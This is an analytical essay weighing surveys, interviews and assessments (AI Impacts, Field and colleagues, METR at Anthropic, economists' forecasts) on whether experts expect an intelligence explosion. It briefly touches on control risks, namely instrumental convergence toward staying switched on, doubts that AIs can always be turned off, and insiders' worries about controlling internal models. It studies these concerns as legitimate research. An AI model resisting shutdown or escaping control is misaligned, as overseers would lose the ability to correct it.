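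The respondents disagreed. Each of the five answers attracted less than a quarter of them, and four were almost equally popular. If we treat each answer as the midpoint of its band, the average probability was about 44%.

Grace and colleagues write in a chart caption that since 2016 a majority have thought the speed-up quite likely, likely or about an even chance. That is true of 2023, though the rounded figures for 2016 add up to exactly 50%. It is equally true that 71% of the 2023 respondents thought the argument no better than about even. Anyone who counts the undecided 24% as supporters should be willing to let sceptics count them too. (The labels on the same chart pair "quite likely" with 0–20%, which is a misprint.)

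Even 29% probably overstates how many expected a strong singularity. The argument begins with an "if", so a person could accept it while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research. It also contains the word "could", so someone who thinks a feedback loop might produce a tenfold speed-up, but probably won't, could reasonably call it broadly correct.

### What happens after HLMI

The second version, which did not use the word "could", asked participants to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it was that global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence. The median estimate from 298 answers was 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty years.

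So the typical respondent thought a dramatic speed-up would probably follow HLMI, but probably not immediately. If the probability rises steadily from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty, it is about 26% at five years, the period in the working definition. That is roughly half of what the "even chance" on the first question might suggest. The difference between "could" and "will" may explain much of the gap.

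These forecasts are conditional on HLMI, so the overall probability is lower. The same survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Multiplying 50% by 26% gives about a 13% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and technological progress then becomes ten times faster within five years. This figure is rough because it combines different people's answers. It would be higher if AI could take over research before it could do every other task, and lower if it included the definition's condition about economic growth, which none of the three versions mentioned.

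The third version of the question was about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", again assuming HLMI. The median of 282 answers was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. AI Impacts calls this the probability of superintelligence, but the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine no more capable than a good accountant would therefore count as vastly better at accountancy if it ran for a few cents an hour.

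Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion", but gave the possibility substantial credence. That seems right to me for the five-year version. Over thirty years, the median participant did expect technology to advance dramatically faster. A newspaper that reported only the 80% figure would be reporting a real result, but one about a much slower event than a strong singularity.

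Answers to another question in the survey may help explain the doubts. Participants estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if various inputs had been halved. They thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, by more than a halving of researchers' effort would have. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort but wouldn't immediately multiply the number of computers, so someone who thinks computing matters most has a reason to expect a slower take-off. This evidence is weak, however, because unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

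### Dates moved, opinions about the explosion didn't

The date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. It then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, fourteen months later, with ChatGPT released between the two.

Researchers' opinions about what would follow HLMI barely changed. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% called the explosion argument likely or quite likely. The medians for a dramatic speed-up after HLMI were 20% and 80% in all three waves up to 2023. The only median in this part of the survey that changed was the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years, which rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% afterwards. The progress of those years seems to have changed researchers' views of when HLMI would arrive much more than their views of what would follow.

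That was reasonable at the time, because a chatbot's ability to write good essays is weak evidence that AI can speed up AI research. More relevant evidence came in 2026, when AI began completing a sizeable share of AI research tasks with people only supervising. The 2023 respondents had expected this work to take a long time to automate. Of the four occupations in the survey, they expected AI researcher to become automatable last, after truck driver, shop assistant and surgeon.

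Among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the typical date for an even chance of automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' forecasts over the following years were still too slow, so researchers would probably give earlier dates now than they did in 2023. It is harder to guess how their answers on the intelligence explosion would have changed. Seeing AI do research could make the feedback loop look more plausible, but seeing it do research for a while without a tenfold speed-up could have the opposite effect.

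### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked some participants when HLMI would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which they call full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

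This 69-year gap isn't an accident of one year's sample, since it was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Expectations that businesses would adopt the machines slowly don't explain it either, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but one possibility is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all jobs, people had to consider four particular jobs and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine a machine doing everything. The question about tasks also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about jobs didn't.

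A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the participants, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible in 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

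People who already had a firm forecast wouldn't change it this much in response to the wording. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered, which fits with only 7.6% saying they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Still, both halves gave earlier dates on average in 2023 than the combined figure for 2022, so the change between the two years was real even if no single date deserves much trust.

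The explosion results have the same problem, because two of the three versions asked participants to assume HLMI. Someone who imagines HLMI arriving in about 2047 may picture a brilliant program that still struggles with physical work such as plumbing. Imagining the end of all human jobs in 2116 means picturing a very different machine, and participants might well give that machine a better chance of transforming technology within two years. Nobody has tested this by replacing HLMI with full automation of labour in the explosion questions, though the change would be easy.

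It also matters which date writers quote. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives 37 years as the time until an even chance of HLMI, and adds that the figure is "biasedly not including data" on full automation of labour. Few people who repeat the HLMI date include this warning. The raw data are public, so others can try different choices. AI Impacts has published a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski with open-source code, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

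### The 85% who didn't reply

The best-known criticism of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is that most of the people invited did not respond. The dispute has been mainly about extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity appeared in headlines in January 2024. A reader commenting on the survey objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI, so they may never have opened it, and would have answered differently. The reader thought a smaller random sample would have been better. With fewer people to contact, an organiser can put much more effort into getting each one to respond.

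The 2022 questionnaire fairly prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's institute. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the logo had led some people to self-select into the survey, and was told that there probably weren't any data on selection bias.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

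Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people could have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. She accepted that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part, but thought there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

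Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given the social impact of such machines little or very little thought. They are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire because of strong feelings about the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so enthusiasts can't have produced that median.

In another result that supports her, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A sample full of worried campaigners would be unlikely to give that answer.

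Her check works less well for the intelligence explosion. It concerned the median answer on extinction, and a small minority can shift a median less easily than it can shift the share of people above a threshold, such as the share who called the explosion argument likely. In the worst case, all of the 10.3% with a particular interest called the argument likely, and none of them should have been in the sample. Support would then fall from 29% to about 21%, a noticeable difference that wouldn't change the conclusion.

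Other gaps in the sample could have pushed the result the opposite way. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were less likely to reply. The sample also included few industry researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading laboratories, so a sample with a representative share of industry researchers might have been somewhat more favourable to the explosion argument.

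For a majority of everyone invited to call the argument likely, about 54% of the 85% who didn't reply would have to think so, nearly twice the 29% among those who did. For 80% support, which would be a reasonable standard for a consensus, the figure would be about 89%. No critic has suggested anything like this, and critics usually complain that the missing researchers are *less* impressed by such ideas. Non-response makes the 29% uncertain, but it is very unlikely that a full response would have shown a consensus in favour of a strong singularity.

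AI Impacts could reduce the uncertainty by comparing early replies with late ones, as in Vickers's polls of scientists, or by sending one short question to a few hundred randomly chosen invitees.

### Surveys with other eligibility rules

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 of four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Its definition of HLMI was easier to meet, requiring a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

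The groups replied at very different rates, and 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees have usually already decided that AGI is worth their time. The median chance of machines greatly surpassing people within thirty years of HLMI was 75% in the pooled sample and 50% among the most cited authors. Within two years of HLMI, the medians were 10% and 5%. The survey predates modern language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good example of how the choice of who counts as an expert can change the result. It also shows that doubts about a very fast take-off are old, and that respondents shared them even though so many were AGI enthusiasts.

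In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation counts or years in the field on the expected date of HLMI. The groups they compared had only about 35 to 65 people each, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is no sign of the pattern seen in climate science, where agreement rose steeply among the most specialised researchers.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that works on human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They mainly sought people who had published at the field's conferences, and 327 of those 6,323 people (about 5%) took part. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

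Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their peers would answer, and some predictions were badly wrong. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. Respondents predicted that 47% of their peers would agree, but only 17% did.

A researcher who reports that "everyone in the field" expects something may therefore be sincere but badly wrong about what colleagues think. Believers in scaling were getting a lot of attention in 2022, which seems to have led their colleagues to overestimate how many of them there were. The survey came a few months before ChatGPT, and language models have improved enormously since then, so far more than 17% might agree today. But researchers could easily still misjudge their colleagues' views, particularly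 on the singularity, about which a few people are very vocal.

In the 2023 Expert Survey, 46% of respondents said they disagreed a moderate amount with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 10% said they disagreed a lot. So more than half didn't think they shared a common view even on the date.

AAAI, whose 2009 panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, asked about scaling in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so the result doesn't show whether experts expect AGI soon, although people often quote it as evidence that they don't. A respondent could doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect someone to invent the missing part within a few years, perhaps with AI's help.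 Current methods don't have to be sufficient for a strong singularity, as long as AI becomes good enough at research to find better ones.

The phrase "current approaches" has also become less clear. Since early 2025, developers have kept improving models through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that lets models act as agents, as well as by making them larger. People who agree on these facts could disagree about whether this was scaling up or something new. Still, the 76% figure shows that most of this group didn't think it was already clear how to reach AGI, and many forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion assume that it more or less is.

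O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, more than any wave of the Expert Survey did. Grace compares the two surveys in the FAQ and puts the response rate of O'Donovan's at 4%. She adds that the organisers didn't choose whom to invite by a transparent method, apparently left out 20% of the completed questionnaires, and didn't report any attempt to measure non-response bias. She has an obvious interest in the comparison, but her point about response rates is sound. With thousands of answers, random error is tiny in either survey, and the main risk is that the people who replied differ from those who didn't. A larger sample doesn't reduce that risk if a smaller share of the people invited reply.

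O'Donovan and colleagues mostly wanted to know researchers' attitudes and whether the public debate about AI represented them, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on predictions. Their results are useful for learning what researchers want or worry about, but can't be used to estimate how many expect technology to advance ten times faster.

The same is true of a survey reported in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The wording and the samples differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. If it is real,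 researchers have become more worried as AI has become more capable. However, they may want to slow down because of lost jobs, fake videos or engineered viruses, and not only because of an intelligence explosion.

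## The views of people closest to the work

Few respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. An alternative is to interview a few people who have thought at length about automated AI research. They can explain their reasons, which respondents to a short questionnaire mostly can't, but it is hard to find them without favouring one side.

### Twenty-five interviews

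In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that could contribute seriously to developing advanced AI. About 14% of the 182 people they invited accepted, close to the Expert Survey's 15%.

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself), which turned up critics of the idea as well as defenders. Eight came from relevant workshops, including one on self-improving models, at two AI conferences in 2024. The other ten came through personal referrals and professional contacts, including people the team knew from a training programme in AI safety. The team asked early participants to suggest others who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them.

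Asking for dissenters was a good precaution, and the sample includes sceptics, but all three routes favour people who find the subject worth discussing. Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample wasn't random and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

| Group | People | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at leading laboratories | 4 | Mixed |
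| Universities | 9 | Spread out, several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies | 3 | Mostly major obstacles |
| Non-profits | 2 | Mostly major obstacles |

Current and former laboratory staff make up 11 of the 25 (44%), so an overall percentage from this sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The classification is also rough. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts into the categories in the table, and one author alone developed the study's other categories, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed.

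Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI tools first speed up programmers, then take over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole projects alone. Participants disagreed about what would happen after that and how hard the last step would be. Laboratory staff mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

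Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that even experienced scientists can't tell in advance which ideas will matter, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

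Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts include some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. In these interviews, "explosive growth" meant growth in AI's capabilities, not in the economy, and the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion without a minimum speed or deadline. The interviews therefore show that nearly everyone in this group thought a feedback loop was possible, but not how many expected technology to advance ten times faster within five years.

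### Why concern isn't a forecast

Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Readers could easily mistake this for 80% expecting an intelligence explosion.

As with the signed statements about risk, someone can call a danger severe because of the harm it would do, without expecting it to happen. Participants in 18 of the interviews gave a reason that fits this pattern. They said automated research would make every other AI risk worse because dangerous capabilities of all kinds would arrive sooner.

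Of the 25 participants, 20 named the risk and 16 voiced scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Some of the participants' worries don't depend on explosive growth. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it, which could happen if progress merely doubled or tripled. Six worried about one company or country gaining too much power, and six about researchers and other workers becoming irrelevant.

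### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction and similar risks, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the 48 who answered a second question gave a 25% chance by 2030.

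These leaders agreed fairly closely on when AGI would arrive, with the middle half of their answers between 2031 and 2036. By 2035, 73% gave it at least an even chance. Even in this group, only 22% gave it an even chance by 2030, four years away.

Their median is 14 years earlier than the Expert Survey's median for every task (2047) and 83 years earlier than its median for every job (2116). Part of the difference must come from the easier definition, which covers 90% of jobs rather than all of them, and from the two years of rapid progress between the surveys. Selection probably explains much of the rest, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom choose careers in AI safety.

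The survey covered when AGI would arrive but not how fast technology would advance afterwards, so it doesn't show how many of the 59 leaders, if any, expect a strong singularity within five years of AGI. One respondent remarked that many arguments for slow change concern the period after AGI, when businesses have to put it to use. People who cite the survey as evidence of support for a strong singularity have to assume that the leaders expect rapid change in that period.

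The leaders also disagreed about danger. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading figures who held those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that the group was heavily selected.

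### Does familiarity change opinions?

If insiders hold unusual views because they know more, people outside the laboratories who know more about the subject should hold similar views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested something close to this. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements.

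One safety idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Another safety idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew this idea were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated (correlation −0.23).

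A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. It may also come partly from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. There were apparently only seven or eight of them, judging by the published averages, but their answers were extreme. Calculating the correlation among academics alone would show how much remains.

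Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Another possible explanation is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. A small experiment in the survey could have helped to separate the two explanations. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about the nine statements again. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

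The experiment suggests that the arguments don't persuade people when they first read them. It doesn't rule out an effect of knowledge, because a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what months of study would do. Participants also had different kinds of knowledge, and the most worried were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

Field's survey didn't ask about an intelligence explosion. The closest statement was that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. Concern about risk again did not imply a forecast that AGI is near. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

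### Knowledge, selection and stakes

The gap between laboratory staff and academics may exist because laboratory staff know more, or because they are a selected group with a stake in the answer.

Laboratory staff do have relevant experience. One of those interviewed by Field and colleagues described colleagues who remembered objections from two and four years earlier and had watched them fail. Events since the interviews have mostly supported the staff's views. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. An unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. This counts against the idea that AI can only do routine work, but the PhD student's point about judging ideas still partly holds, because nobody can check a research direction the way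 mathematicians can check a proof.

There is also a selection effect. Laboratory staff among the participants mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the laboratories. Sceptics pointed out that laboratories answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan. An employee who came to believe that it wouldn't work would also have to doubt the company's plan.

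Academics face pressures too. One professor told interviewers that scepticism is part of academic culture, and another participant said that anyone who brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Laboratory leaders, by contrast, encouraged such discussions. Participants also reported that colleagues in similar institutions tended to think alike, so neither group's opinions are fully independent.

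Former laboratory staff would make a useful test, since they had inside knowledge and no longer depend on the company for a salary. The four in the study had mixed views, but four people are too few to settle much. They may also have left because they disagreed, or may still own shares.

Both explanations are probably true, and how much each matters depends on the claim. Laboratory staff see daily evidence that others don't about whether AI speeds up AI research, but this gives them no similar advantage in forecasting economic growth.

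### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

A small team from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and compared insiders' impressions with internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

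Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's team guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

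This is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. A twofold speed-up in a single company's models is still far from a strong singularity, but the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the argument further. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see its unredacted version. Her reasoning has four steps:

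1. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
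3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.
4. If better AI keeps increasing this labour, progress will keep accelerating. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. But such reports are weak support. In a May review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's tendency to answer such questions inaccurately. It has also become difficult to measure the speed-up by experiment. When METR (2026) tried to do so with programmers, more and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

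Cotra's calculation can also support the sceptics. If Anthropic's researchers work ten times faster but progress has only doubled, limits on computing power and the shortage of easy ideas are already cancelling most of the gain. By the same square-root rule, a tenfold speed-up in AI progress would require at least a hundredfold increase in labour. Believers can answer that companies might get that much labour by copying AI, but the copies need computing power too.

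### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check much of the case for its conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it said this information could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

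Evidence like this can make insiders and outsiders disagree without either being unreasonable. Suppose both initially give a claim a 20% chance of being true. An insider then sees data that are ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and raises the probability to 71%. The outsider learns only that the insider is convinced. Because of whom the company hires and what it sells, the outsider might think insiders would be convinced 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. In that case, the outsider should raise the probability only to 27%. Hearing from more insiders would add little, because they share the same data.

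METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so it does not amount to a proof. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project judged a twofold speed-up likely.

Outsiders can use public data to check one part of the claim, that AI has been improving faster. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It also found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. These findings don't show whether AI's help with research caused the acceleration.

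Published numbers can also be ambiguous. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to calculate that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

Outsiders who read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report could not know how close the company's estimate of AI's effect on research speed was to a factor of two. In that version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of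 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

As Cotra describes it, that threshold requires Anthropic to observe *or expect* progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that the decision rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that it didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier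 one was only about that model, while the announcement was about where the research is going.

Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast by people with excellent information, and outsiders can't treat it as a measurement. It is also hard to tell whether the company's interests favored overstating or understating its progress. Investors may like fast progress, but announcing that a safety threshold has been met could bring regulation, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus.

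An independent team with access to private data is probably the best remedy available. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its AI, and had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Outsiders who trust METR can reasonably raise their estimates, but they then depend on one team's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had persuaded many people to expect faster progress. If a survey now found more support for an intelligence explosion, some of that support would come from people who had read METR's assessment.

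This problem may get worse. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Keeping the models internal would protect companies' lead and save computing power for their own research, but independent researchers could not test the models that matter most.

### An unnamed "many"

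The news site Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

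Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real and that more than one person shares the worry. Anonymity probably helped some of them speak against their employer's interest. Such testimony is more credible than a chief executive's prediction of rapid progress, because an employee who thinks the company's best product should not be released is hard to accuse of trying to sell it.

It is unclear how many employees share the worry. "Many" could mean 50 people or most of the staff, and some of the sources may not have been employees. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think everything is going well. The company replies that Mills quotes are about safety policy and don't include a figure for staff opinion.

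The sources were worried about whether people can control the models, so their worry also isn't a forecast of a strong singularity. Mills reports that recent advances, including some in AI research itself, have shocked researchers inside the companies, but also that the internal models have yet to surpass people in virtually every field.

A proper survey of insiders would be fairly easy to organise. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a third party survey or interview employees and managers, ideally in the same way at every AI company. The organiser could give all technical staff the working definition of a strong singularity, ask for a probability and a date, and publish how many people didn't answer. A percentage could then replace "many", and employees wouldn't have to reveal confidential evidence.

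## What economists forecast for growth

Predicting explosive growth is making a claim about the economy, so any count of experts should include economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030, close to its recent rate.

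### Who the economists were

Of the 69 economists, 43 worked on economic growth and technological change and 24 on the economics of AI. The other two came from a list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues took names from publication records, conference programmes and the staff of the top 100 economics departments. They invited the most cited authors first from some lists and chose at random from others. The eligibility rule was fair because the choice didn't depend on anyone's opinion of explosive growth.

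Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The experts earned $100 an hour and had to write down their reasons. These economists therefore thought much harder about their answers than most survey respondents do, but people willing to spend a working day on such questions may not be typical of their profession.

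The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "leading economists". That is generous, since 63% had never published in a top-five economics journal, though 58% had at least 1,000 citations.

The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those on the invitation lists. North Americans were 35% of the participants but 55% of the lists, so Karger and colleagues gave the North Americans' answers more weight, and they made a similar adjustment for years of experience. The weighting lowered the growth forecasts somewhat. It can't correct the forecasts if the economists who replied thought differently from those of similar experience on the same continent who didn't. The AI experts and superforecasters were too few to reweight, so their results describe only the people who took part.

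### Three scenarios for 2030

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and said how likely each was to be the best match:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
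- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten research projects from years to months or even days, write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory.

For each ability in the scenarios, AI had to perform as cheaply and reliably as a person. But the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

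On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. Shortening a project from years to the same number of months makes it twelve times faster, so forecasts for the rapid scenario show what economists think would happen to growth if AI could deliver roughly the technological part of a strong singularity.

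### The growth forecasts

The growth figures below are median forecasts of average annual growth in US output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Karger and colleagues calculated the probabilities in the last two columns by fitting a curve to each person's forecasts and combining the curves.

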